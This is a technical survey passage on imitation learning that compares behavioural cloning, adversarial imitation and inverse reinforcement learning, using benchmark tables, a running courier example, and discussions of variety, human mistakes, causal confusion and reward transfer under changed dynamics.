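In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL did much better than cloning when demonstrations were scarce. This could be because adversarial methods match the demonstrator's states as well as his actions, which would reduce compounding error. But most of them also replace cloning's forward KL with a divergence that more heavily penalises behaviour he would avoid, and this could also explain some of the gain.

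Ghasemipour and colleagues used FAIRL, their forward-KL counterpart of AIRL, to separate these explanations. If avoiding the demonstrator's rare behaviour were the main advantage, FAIRL should do about as badly as cloning. These are the average returns, the first three columns with 4 demonstrations and the last with 32:

| Task | Cloning, 4 | AIRL, 4 | FAIRL, 4 | Cloning, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
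| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 | 872 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 | 147 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 | 726 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 | 2,253 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, and both did far better than cloning. With 32 demonstrations, they also came close to DAgger, which was designed to correct the mismatch in states. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that matching states accounts for most of the advantage over cloning. They leave open whether avoiding the demonstrator's rare behaviour also helps, since testing that would require demonstrators who do the same task in several different ways.

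The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the divergence. FAIRL's reward can push a policy in the wrong direction for a single update, as in the courier example, so FAIRL may not behave like an exact minimiser of forward KL. The comparison also put cloning at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept only one step in twenty from each demonstration. Thirty-two demonstrations contained about as many recorded steps as 1.6 complete ones, although they covered a wider range of situations. The adversarial methods could make up for the missing steps with experience from the simulator.

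Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, ran a comparison with complete demonstrations. They tested cloning and six other imitation algorithms on a public set of recordings and gave each the same budget for tuning. Apart from cloning, every method also had a million simulator steps. The table compares cloning with GAIL, which they updated with later improvements:

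| Task | Cloning, 5 | GAIL, 5 | Cloning, 10 | GAIL, 10 | Cloning, 25 | GAIL, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 588 | 5,439 | 2,179 | 5,368 | 4,698 | 5,558 |
| HalfCheetah | 52 | 11,239 | 184 | 11,571 | 5,551 | 11,392 |
| Hopper | 701 | 3,518 | 1,139 | 3,581 | 3,272 | 3,468 |
| Walker2D | 909 | 5,110 | 4,688 | 5,042 | 4,956 | 5,056 |

With 5 complete demonstrations, GAIL scored far higher than cloning on every task. With 25, cloning reached 98% of GAIL's score on Walker2D, 94% on Hopper and 85% on Ant, but only about half on HalfCheetah. So on most of these tasks, 25 demonstrations were enough to remove most of GAIL's advantage.

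Matching states did not by itself make a method work with little data. AdRIL, a simpler algorithm that also compares the learner's behaviour with the demonstrator's, nearly equalled GAIL with 25 demonstrations. With 5, it succeeded on Hopper but failed on the other three tasks. Arulkumaran and Lillrank couldn't get the updated versions of three of the six algorithms to work well, so some of GAIL's advantage may come from years of engineering work on it.

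### What the theory of matching explains

AdRIL comes from a theory of *moment matching* that Swamy and colleagues published in 2021. A moment here is the average value of some function of the learner's behaviour, such as a possible reward. If the learner's average reward per step is within ε of the demonstrator's for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, their expected returns over T steps differ by at most εT. Behavioural cloning can't compare these averages because its training doesn't include the states the clone itself reaches, so its bound remains quadratic in T.

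This explains why matching can avoid quadratic growth once the learner has a close match, but not how many demonstrations it needs to get one. Liu and colleagues collected bounds for tasks with a finite number of states, S. To keep the shortfall below Δ points, ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of demonstrations are:

| Method | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Cloning | S × T² / Δ |
| Adversarial imitation | S × T² / Δ² |
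| DAgger | μ × S × T / Δ |

Halving the permitted shortfall doubles the number of demonstrations needed for cloning and quadruples it for adversarial imitation. A clone can learn what a deterministic demonstrator does in a state from a single visit, but estimating how often he goes there takes many visits. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial methods need more demonstrations than cloning, the opposite of the benchmark results.

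That conclusion holds only for shortfalls below one point. If a learner may lose 10 points on a task of 100 steps, the table gives 1,000 × S for cloning and 100 × S for adversarial imitation. But if the policy is shared across steps, Foster and colleagues' bound removes a factor of T from the cloning figure, which drops to about 10 × S. Adversarial imitation then has no advantage, so the bounds no longer explain why it does better with few demonstrations and cloning catches up later. All of these are upper limits, so they can't show which method needs fewer demonstrations, and none applies directly to the continuous actions in the benchmarks.

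The 2025 work on continuous actions provides a better explanation. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to learners that have only recordings, whereas the adversarial methods in these benchmarks could also use a simulator to learn what happens when they go off course. Zhang and colleagues greatly improved cloning on HalfCheetah, the task where it was still furthest behind with 25 demonstrations, by adding noise to the demonstrator's actions. They used no discriminator, learned reward or rollouts of the learner, which suggests that the clone's main problem there was a lack of examples of recovery.

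## Variety, habits and mistakes: which parts of human behaviour survive

Most benchmarks score an imitator by the reward it earns, so an imitator can do well without behaving much like the demonstrator. A high score isn't enough for someone who wants realistic simulated traffic or a chess partner that plays like a person. People do the same job in several ways, act on information that wasn't recorded, and make mistakes. Each of the three methods treats these features differently.

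### Several good ways to do one job

When a learner can't copy all of a person's ways of doing a task, the divergence determines which ones it gives up. Ke and colleagues tested this on a single choice between three actions. The demonstrator picks a half the time, b half the time and never c. The learner has only three policies available. A always picks a, B always picks b, and M picks a and b equally often but sometimes picks c as well. The definitions give these scores, where lower is better:

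| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| M, picking c 20% of the time | 0.22 | infinite | 0.07 |
| M, picking c 50% of the time | 0.69 | infinite | 0.22 |
| M, picking c 80% of the time | 1.61 | infinite | 0.42 |

Forward KL favours M even when M picks c 80% of the time. Researchers call this *mode-covering* because the learner does everything the demonstrator does, but also does other things. Reverse KL favours A or B, which is called *mode-seeking* because the learner keeps one of the demonstrator's behaviours and drops the rest. Jensen–Shannon, the divergence GAIL is based on, favours M at first, but favours A or B once M picks c more than half the time.

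The second test was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the middle. The demonstrator sometimes passed it on one side and sometimes on the other. Ke and colleagues calculated the exact divergence for every available policy. The best policy under reverse KL kept to one of the demonstrator's routes. The best policy under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon was a compromise between the two routes, and they class this compromise as unsafe. Training the policies step by step, as one would in a larger task, gave the same pattern.

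The two main papers on this subject describe GAIL differently. Ke and colleagues call its divergence mode-covering, while Ghasemipour and colleagues call GAIL and AIRL more mode-seeking than cloning. Both descriptions are reasonable, because GAIL's divergence, Jensen–Shannon, is more mode-seeking than forward KL and more mode-covering than reverse KL. As the table shows, the outcome also depends on how bad the available compromise is.

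There is less evidence from realistic tasks. Ke and colleagues also compared a reverse-KL learner with GAIL on six simulated robots, but the demonstrators were trained networks with only one way of moving, so the experiment could not show how either learner handles variety. Both learners also got stuck until the researchers mixed in some of the true reward. The reverse-KL learner then scored higher on three tasks and about the same on the others. The evidence for using reverse KL on varied human behaviour therefore comes mainly from very small problems.

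Whether mode-seeking is desirable depends on the purpose. A racing car needs only one way round an obstacle, and one the demonstrator has used is probably safe. A traffic simulator that dropped every uncommon manoeuvre would be much less useful.

A more flexible policy can avoid the compromise. The InfoGAIL method (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy a random label at the start of each trajectory. The policy earns a bonus if a second network can predict the label from the policy's states and actions. This could solve the courier's problem of mixed trips. If 70% of trips get one label and 30% the other, and the label has to be predictable from each turn, both turns on a trip must agree. Ke and colleagues expect this approach to be too slow when a demonstrator has many styles.

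### Variety in language models

Language models are flexible enough to represent many styles, but they learn from limited data. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the usual log loss with GAIL and with a version of IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that needs no discriminator. For each token in the training text, their version minimises

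log( 1 / π(a | s) ) + λ × ( V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′) )²

The first term is the log loss. V(s) is the estimated value of the text so far, and the second bracketed expression is the token's implicit reward under the model, up to a scale factor. Penalising the square of this reward ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows. When λ = 0, the method is behavioural cloning. The method needs no rollouts for any λ, so it takes little more time than cloning on the smallest model timed.

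Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters to summarise news articles and solve school mathematics problems. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score for how similar a model's outputs are to one another. IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly and variety more. Adding a randomness bonus to cloning was a poor substitute because larger bonuses sharply reduced performance.

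They also fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to translate from English to German. The cloned model scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. IQ-Learn scored between 33.7 and 35.7 at every value of λ from 0.05 to 1. Its advantage over cloning was greater when data were scarce or outputs were long. GAIL had to start from a cloned model and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

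Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's outputs are to each other, without comparing their variety with a person's, so these results don't show that IQ-Learn preserves human variety. An imitator of the courier that turned left half the time would be more varied than he is but would copy him less accurately.

The reason for IQ-Learn's extra variety is also unclear. Its penalty comes from a divergence that, like reverse KL, becomes infinite if the learner does something the demonstrator never does, which on its own should reduce variety. But the objective also includes a bonus for randomness, which can increase it. Overfitting may also matter, because on small sets of news summaries the cloned models overfitted badly while IQ-Learn's did not. An overfitted model gives too much probability to the exact wording it has seen, so preventing overfitting can increase variety whatever the divergence.

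In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models using reverse KL with a bonus for randomness. These models produced more varied text than models trained with log loss and did about as well on the tasks. With unlimited data, log loss reproduces how often a person makes each choice, but fine-tuning sets are often so small that overfitting affects variety more than the direction of the KL does.

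### Pauses and private information

Some habits, such as pausing, are hard to copy because the record leaves out what drives them. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group recorded 610,608 episodes of two people in a virtual playroom, one typing a request and the other carrying it out. At most time steps, a given control received no input.

Suppose the courier always waits ten steps on a doorstep before he rings, and the state doesn't change while he waits. He therefore rings on one in eleven of his steps there. A memoryless clone rings with probability 1/11 at each step, so it also waits ten steps on average. But it rings at once on 9% of visits and waits more than twenty steps on 14%. If it always took its most probable action instead, it would never ring. Matching occupancy measures wouldn't correct the clone's waiting times, because it already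 spends the right share of its steps waiting. The learner would need a timer or some other form of memory.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) suggest that pauses are one reason human demonstrators are harder to imitate than trained networks. They trained more than 500,000 adversarial imitators to find out which design choices matter. They had human recordings for two tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opened a door or hammered in a nail.

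The best choice of reward and discriminator depended on who gave the demonstrations. AIRL's reward worked best for demonstrations by trained networks, while GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), worked best for human ones. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states improved results on most tasks with network demonstrations but worsened them with human ones. Human demonstrations also required smaller discriminators and stronger measures against overfitting, which suggests that a discriminator can easily overfit to personal quirks.

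Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's reward did better because the learner couldn't match the people exactly. Each person decided when the task was finished, but every learner had to continue for 200 steps. Such a mismatch can make the reverse KL divergence infinite, but not the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations were probably failures. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about the many benchmarks whose demonstrations all come from neural networks.

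Memory can't help when the demonstrator uses information that was never recorded. Suppose the courier chooses his side of town from a delivery list that the camera doesn't record. A clone with memory can match his mix of trips exactly, 70% all-left and 30% all-right, but it chooses between them at random, so it goes to the side on the list on only 58% of trips. A policy that always turns left would go to the listed side on 70% of trips, although its behaviour would resemble his much less.

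A discriminator couldn't detect this problem even if it judged whole trips, because the clone makes each kind of trip exactly as often as the courier. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a preference for the left from the list. Copying variety at random is harmless if the variety is a matter of taste, but it can be worse than no variety at all if the variety is a response to hidden information.

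### How closely do imitators resemble people?

Chess is useful for measuring resemblance because websites store millions of games between people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train Maia, a set of networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from players of a particular strength and predicted about half of their moves. Stockfish, an engine that searches for the best move, matched the person's move only a third to two-fifths of the time. Maia's accuracy rose by two or three percentage points when the networks also received the recent moves, although a perfect player would need only the current position.

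No network can predict every move, since players of equal strength often choose differently in the same position. Some of this variation comes from stable personal habits. McIlroy-Young and colleagues later adapted Maia to individual players in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022). The adapted networks predicted each player's moves more accurately and could help identify who had played a given set of games. A network trained to copy many players therefore mixes habits that no single player combines.

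Strong players also calculate ahead, which is hard to learn from their moves alone. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie to predict moves, thinking times and resignations. They added a search that ran longer in positions where a person would think longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, this version's strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average, a gap at which the stronger player would expect to score about 57%. Without the search, the gap was substantially larger.

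Driving allows researchers to compare the methods more directly. Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022), in *SHAIL*, trained imitators on recordings of cars at a roundabout. Each imitator controlled the acceleration of one car along its recorded path, while the other cars mostly repeated their recorded movements. Their own method, SHAIL, trains a policy adversarially to choose between fixed manoeuvres and rules out those that seem likely to cause a crash. These are the results for traffic from the same recording as the training data:

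| Driver | Trips without a collision | Position error after 10 seconds | Mismatch in accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 100% | – | – |
| Cloning | 45% | 22.0 m | 0.275 |
| GAIL | 68% | 14.9 m | 0.016 |
| SHAIL | 78% | 14.7 m | 0.312 |

The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the imitator's accelerations and the recorded ones. GAIL matched people's accelerations far better than cloning did. SHAIL had the fewest collisions, but its accelerations were the least like people's because it holds acceleration constant during each manoeuvre. The recorded drivers never crashed, but every imitator crashed on more than a fifth of its trips, so an imperfect imitator adds its own mistakes to those it copies.

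This comparison used a simple clone that predicted a bell curve of accelerations from the car's current surroundings. More recent clones are much stronger. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2025) began with a clone that predicts each car's movements as tokens. They let it drive in simulation, picking whichever of its most likely moves kept it closest to the recorded path, and trained it to return to that path. Their model with 7 million parameters outperformed one from the same family with 102 million, and led Waymo's public ranking of realistic traffic simulators when they submitted it. Their method used neither a discriminator nor a learned reward. As with the noisy demonstrations on HalfCheetah, much of the clone's weakness came from a lack of practice at recovering from mistakes.

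People can also judge resemblance directly. For the playroom, DeepMind's researchers asked people to watch videos of the trained agents or interact with them. The best agents had practised with another agent and learned from extra training signals, including one based on inverse reinforcement learning. They did better than agents trained by cloning alone. This is evidence that cloning left something out, but because several things changed at once, the improvement can't all be credited to distribution matching.

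### The wrong bell

In one playroom episode, a person asked for the object next to the magenta table, presumably meaning a red toy aeroplane. The other player picked up a blue keyboard, which was also near the table. The researchers counted this as a success, but someone who knew that the first player wanted the aeroplane might call it a mistake, and the recording alone isn't enough to decide which it was.

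Suppose the courier has a parcel for one of two flats, and on 10% of trips he rings the wrong bell. A perfect clone also rings the wrong bell 10% of the time, as does a learner that matches his behaviour distribution exactly. GAIL's reward discourages a learner from being more careful, because it is higher for actions the learner takes less often than the courier. If the learner rings the wrong bell on only 1% of trips, a perfect discriminator gives a reward of 2.40 for the wrong bell and 0.65 for the right one.

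Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the same record is evidence of a preference. The courier rings the right bell nine times as often as the wrong one, so the inferred reward for the right bell is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A machine that maximises this reward always rings the right bell, so it doesn't reproduce the courier's mistake.

Now suppose the labels beside the bells are confusing, and they mislead him on 60% of trips. He rings the wrong bell 1.5 times as often as the right one. The model infers that he prefers the wrong bell by ln 1.5, or 0.41, and the optimiser always rings it. By pursuing the inferred reward harder than the courier did, the machine has turned a frequent mistake into a permanent one. The table shows how often each imitator rings the wrong bell:

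| Imitator | Courier slips on 10% of trips | Labels mislead him on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Clone that samples its actions | 10% | 60% |
| Exact distribution matching | 10% | 60% |
| Inferred reward, β = 1 | 10% | 60% |
| Inferred reward, β = 2 | 1% | 69% |
| Inferred reward, no limit on β | 0% | 100% |
| Clone that takes its most probable action | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows are the same, so for an isolated choice, recovering the reward has no advantage over taking the clone's most probable action. Maia plays chess by choosing the most probable move, which removes blunders that only a few players would make in a given position and keeps those that most would make.

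A recovered reward can be more useful when it covers many related choices. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained models with a version of IQ-Learn that also used some of the model's own outputs, then tested whether the recovered rewards agreed with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation, was 0.64 on one measure of summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. For the cloned models it was close to zero throughout. But most of these measures compare the output with human text, so they can't show whether the reward would be lower for mistakes people often make.

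Distribution matching can also remove rare mistakes if the learner can't match the demonstrator exactly. A policy that never rings the wrong bell has a reverse KL of only 0.11 from the courier who slips on 10% of trips. But the score would be the same if he rang the second bell on purpose because he sometimes had a parcel for that flat. A divergence depends only on how often he takes each action, so a method that drops rare slips for this reason also drops rare deliberate choices.

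Some methods try to separate good demonstrations from bad ones. In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) assume that an unknown fraction of the demonstrations are optimal. Their method repeatedly selects the demonstrations that best match the learner's current behaviour, which they expect to start close to the poor demonstrations and move towards the good ones. This is reasonable when bad demonstrations look like a beginner's clumsy attempts. It seems less likely to help with the confusing labels, because the wrong bell should be no easier for a learner to ring than the right one.

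### Why behaviour alone can't identify mistakes

The natural remedy is to infer the courier's mistakes along with his reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour can't provide enough information for this. They describe a person as a reward R combined with a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward into a policy:

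p(R) = π

We observe π and want to recover both p and R. The misled courier might want the right bell and misread the labels 60% of the time. He might want the wrong bell and miss it 40% of the time. Or he might have no preference and ring the bells in these proportions out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so recording more trips can't help us choose between them.

One might choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and show that this doesn't solve the problem:

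1. Running any suitable planner on its reward produces the person's policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Take the shortest program for the policy and define a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else. Add a planner that maximises reward. Together they reproduce the policy and treat every action as intended.
3. Reverse the sign of that reward and add a planner that minimises it. The pair again reproduces the policy, but now every action is the worst possible one.
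4. Alternatively, make the reward zero everywhere and let the planner ignore it and follow the policy. Nothing the person does then reveals a preference.

Each pair in the last three steps needs only a few more lines of code than the policy, however complicated the person is, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation is probably longer because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes, although this last point is an argument about what is likely and the rest is a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observed behaviour can test them.

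If the courier rings the wrong bell, apologises and then rings the other one, most people would conclude that he had made a mistake. They would be assuming that people correct actions they regret, which is a good assumption but doesn't come from the recordings. Without it, a planner and reward could equally describe a man who likes to ring both bells and apologise in between.

In practice, no real system searches through all possible programs. Inverse reinforcement learning normally fixes the planner, usually as some version of the Boltzmann model, and infers only the reward. It then matters how wrong the planner can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

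Skalse and Abate studied this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For the version of the Boltzmann model that scores single actions instead of whole trajectories, they prove that even if the model is wrong about the person, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies if and only if the person's most frequent actions in every state are exactly the best ones. The exact rate of mistakes doesn't matter as long as this condition holds. The courier who slips on 10% of trips meets it, but the one misled by the labels on 60% does not.

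Wrong assumptions about how a person values the future are more dangerous. Suppose the courier chooses a job that pays 10 coins today over one that pays 15 next week. A learner that assumes he is perfectly patient will infer that he dislikes something about the second job. Skalse and Abate show that the standard models generally aren't robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured these errors and concluded that even a very mild misspecification can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

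Two standard models can recover opposite preferences from the same person's behaviour. Take the courier who waits ten steps before ringing. If the model scores each action by the best return that could follow, the recovered reward must favour waiting, because he waits at ten steps out of eleven. An agent optimising that reward waits for ever. Ziebart and colleagues' model scores whole trajectories, and the best fit gives each step of waiting a reward of ln(10/11), or −0.095. Ringing at once is then the most probable single trajectory, and long waits are common only because there are so many possible lengths. An agent optimising this reward rings immediately. If the courier was using the time to check the address, neither model recovers that reason.

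### Adding assumptions or learning the biases

If we know why people make mistakes, we can build those reasons into the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences with a model of people who may hold false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards. Such a model could allow for the courier misreading labels. It would still need something to make this explanation more probable than a liking for the wrong bell, such as a prior assumption that couriers usually want to deliver parcels correctly.

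The learner can also infer the biases from cases where the goal is known. Suppose a dispatcher reveals the intended flat for 100 of the courier's trips to doors with confusing labels, and the courier rang the wrong bell on 60 of them. At another door with the same kind of labels, he rings the upper bell on 60% of trips. The learner can infer that he wanted the lower one. This avoids the impossibility argument because the dispatcher's information isn't part of the courier's behaviour. But the learner must assume that the courier makes the same mistakes at the new door as at the others.

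In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated demonstrators plan, biases included, and then used it to infer their rewards. The learned planner could lead to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network introduced errors that far outweighed the gain. They recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and building in what is known about human biases.

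A simpler assumption is that the person wants the same thing in many situations. Suppose the courier visits ten buildings equally often. He rings the wrong bell on 10% of trips to nine of them, and misleading labels cause him to ring the wrong one on 60% of trips to the tenth. A model with a single reward for ringing the bell that matches the parcel fits his average success rate of 85% and infers a preference of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, for that bell. The optimiser then rings the matching bell everywhere, including at the tenth building, where the courier is usually wrong. It would also do so if he had a good reason to ring a different bell there, such as a customer's request to leave parcels with the neighbour.

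## What each method does when the situation changes

A machine that learned from the courier may have to start from a junction he never used, drive through a town where a road has since closed, or share the road with drivers who treat it differently from how they would treat him. The unused junction is a new state, but the dynamics are unchanged. A closed road changes the dynamics, because an action no longer leads where it did. Other drivers can also change where an action leads, and they can do so in response to the machine's behaviour.

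### Unfamiliar states

A cloned policy can only extrapolate at a junction that isn't in the demonstrations. An adversarial learner may have trained at that junction if its rollouts passed through it, but its policy is also fixed once training ends.

A recovered reward helps at a new junction only if it is also correct for streets the courier never used, and his recordings contain little information about those streets. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a demonstrator always acts optimally, his trajectories barely constrain the reward in states he never visits. The main restriction is that the reward must not make leaving his usual route better than staying on it.

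### Copying the brake light

A clone can also fail in situations that the recordings do cover. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Each stop lasts for many frames, and the light is already on in most of them, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver is stopping for. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't start braking.

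This is called *causal confusion*, where the policy relies on a by-product of the action instead of its cause. Testing the clone on new recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the light and the braking still occur together in those recordings.

A memory, which the courier's clone needed to avoid mixed trips, can make the problem worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's recent path:

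| Network | Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, but it also did worse on the other measures of driving.

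*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a widespread form of this the *copycat problem*. People's successive actions are so alike that the previous action predicts the next one very well. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 100 frames and then pulls away. After the first frame, a clone that always repeats the previous action predicts 99 of the driver's next 100 actions correctly, but when it drives, it never leaves the light.

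That rule makes only one mistake per red light, but it makes one on nearly every trip. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning is based on the number of trips with at least one error, so it implies that with enough recordings, cloning would favour a better rule, if the network can represent one. Tests by de Haan and colleagues suggest that this can take many recordings. They added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs in simulated control tasks and Atari games. In some tasks the clone then needed many more demonstrations to do as well as before, and in others it failed completely. In Pong, the extra input improved the clone's predictions on held-out recordings but lowered its score when it played.

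### When rollouts and interventions cure the confusion

The fix is data from situations where the cue and the cause do not occur together. With DAgger, for example, when the clone fails to brake for a pedestrian, the demonstrator labels that state "brake" even though the light is off.

De Haan and colleagues look for the misleading inputs more directly. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random subset in each training example, then search for the subset that works best. In one version of the search, they ask the demonstrator what to do in states where the network's actions differ most between subsets. In the other, they let the network act with different subsets and compare the total rewards, which requires a reward signal that imitators usually lack. On Hopper and a simple task called MountainCar, tens of trial runs with the reward-based version brought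 the clone close to the level it reached without the misleading input. The query-based version also improved the clone on both tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

Adversarial imitation can provide the same kind of correction. A car that doesn't brake gets closer to pedestrians than the demonstrator ever did, and the discriminator can detect this. In the same experiments GAIL overcame the confusion on Hopper, although it took about 1,500 episodes. On the Atari games it never did better than chance, so rollouts help only if the learner can get a useful training signal from them.

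These results come mostly from tests with misleading inputs that the researchers inserted. Their search also assumes that each input is either a cause or a distraction, and it worked less well when they scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed the two.

Some later remedies work without questioning the demonstrator or using a reward. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the system's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never hides an input that influences the demonstrator. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* works from recordings alone, but only because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer the clone away from irrelevant parts of the image.

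A learned reward can also rely on misleading cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the reward came from people's comparisons of trajectories. The learned rewards relied on such cues even with large numbers of comparisons.

### A closed road

Suppose the council closes the left road at the courier's second junction. A van that tries to take it stops at a barrier, and the trip fails. Only a trip with two right turns still serves one side of town completely.

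The clone learned from the old recordings, so it still steers left at the second junction 70% of the time and ends those trips at the barrier. An adversarial policy trained before the closure does the same. If it trains again with new rollouts, its target still includes a left turn at the second junction on 35% of all steps, and no policy can now complete that turn. Forward KL is therefore infinite for every policy, and reverse KL can't fall below 0.60. The closest match always turns right at the second junction but still turns left at the first on 70% of trips, because a policy can still match that part of the target.

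A planner can account for the closure, but its plan depends on the reward. If the inferred reward is 0.85 for each completed left turn, the best remaining plan is to turn left and then right, which serves neither side. If the reward is for serving a side completely, the planner turns right twice.

| Learner | Trips that end at the barrier | Trips that serve a side completely |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless clone | 70% | 9% |
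| Clone with memory | 70% | 30% |
| Distribution matching, retrained after the closure | 0% | 30% |
| Optimiser with a reward for left turns | 0% | 0% |
| Optimiser with a reward for serving a side | 0% | 100% |

The retrained learner avoids the barrier only because its discriminator compares completed turns. If it compared steering commands instead, a learner that steered into the barrier on 70% of trips would match the courier's old commands perfectly.

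Including the first turn in the state rules out a reward for left turns alone. But many other rewards still fit the courier's behaviour, and some of them also fail at the barrier.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best. Attach any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state, and let

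r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a trip of two steps, the new discounted return is

[ r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ × [ r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] = r₁ + γr₂ − Φ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₃)

The two terms with Φ(s₂) cancel. On a longer trip, every potential between the start and the end cancels in the same way. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₁) is left. The returns of all trips from s₁ therefore change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

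Suppose the courier's true reward is one point for being in the state "side served". Ignore discounting, and let Φ be 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The command that completes a side now earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the "side served" state earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This moves the point one step earlier, from the result to the steering command that used to produce it.

In the open town, both rewards give one point for a complete trip and nothing for a mixed one, so no recording could distinguish them. After the closure, the original reward gives nothing for driving at the barrier and one point for two right turns. But the shaped reward, if stored as a table of states and commands, still gives a point for steering left after a left turn. An optimiser using that table would lose no points by driving at the barrier, so even a slight preference for the left side would send it there every time.

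The problem arises because a reward stored by state and action can have the old dynamics built into it, as Fu and colleagues point out. Shaping itself isn't at fault, since the van would earn nothing at the barrier if the program recalculated Φ(s′) from where the van actually stopped.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. No left turn ended at a barrier while the road was open, so any reward for that event fits the old recordings equally well. More generally, wherever a state and action have a new distribution of outcomes, the inferred reward can have any expected value. This ambiguity does not arise if the reward can depend only on the state and action, although the ambiguity due to shaping remains.

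### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues' solution was to learn a reward that depends only on the state. They proved that only such a reward can produce the right behaviour under all possible dynamics. In 2017, they tested their method, AIRL, by recovering a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another.

In small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. The version that also used actions recovered the advantage, which depends on the dynamics of the original world. In a world with new dynamics, a policy trained on that advantage did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

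The second test was a maze where the learner had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The rewards that used actions encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked, and GAIL's old policy also failed.

In the third test, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run:

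| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's old policy | −58.8 |
| Reward from an older method that judges whole trajectories, state-only version | −43.4 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

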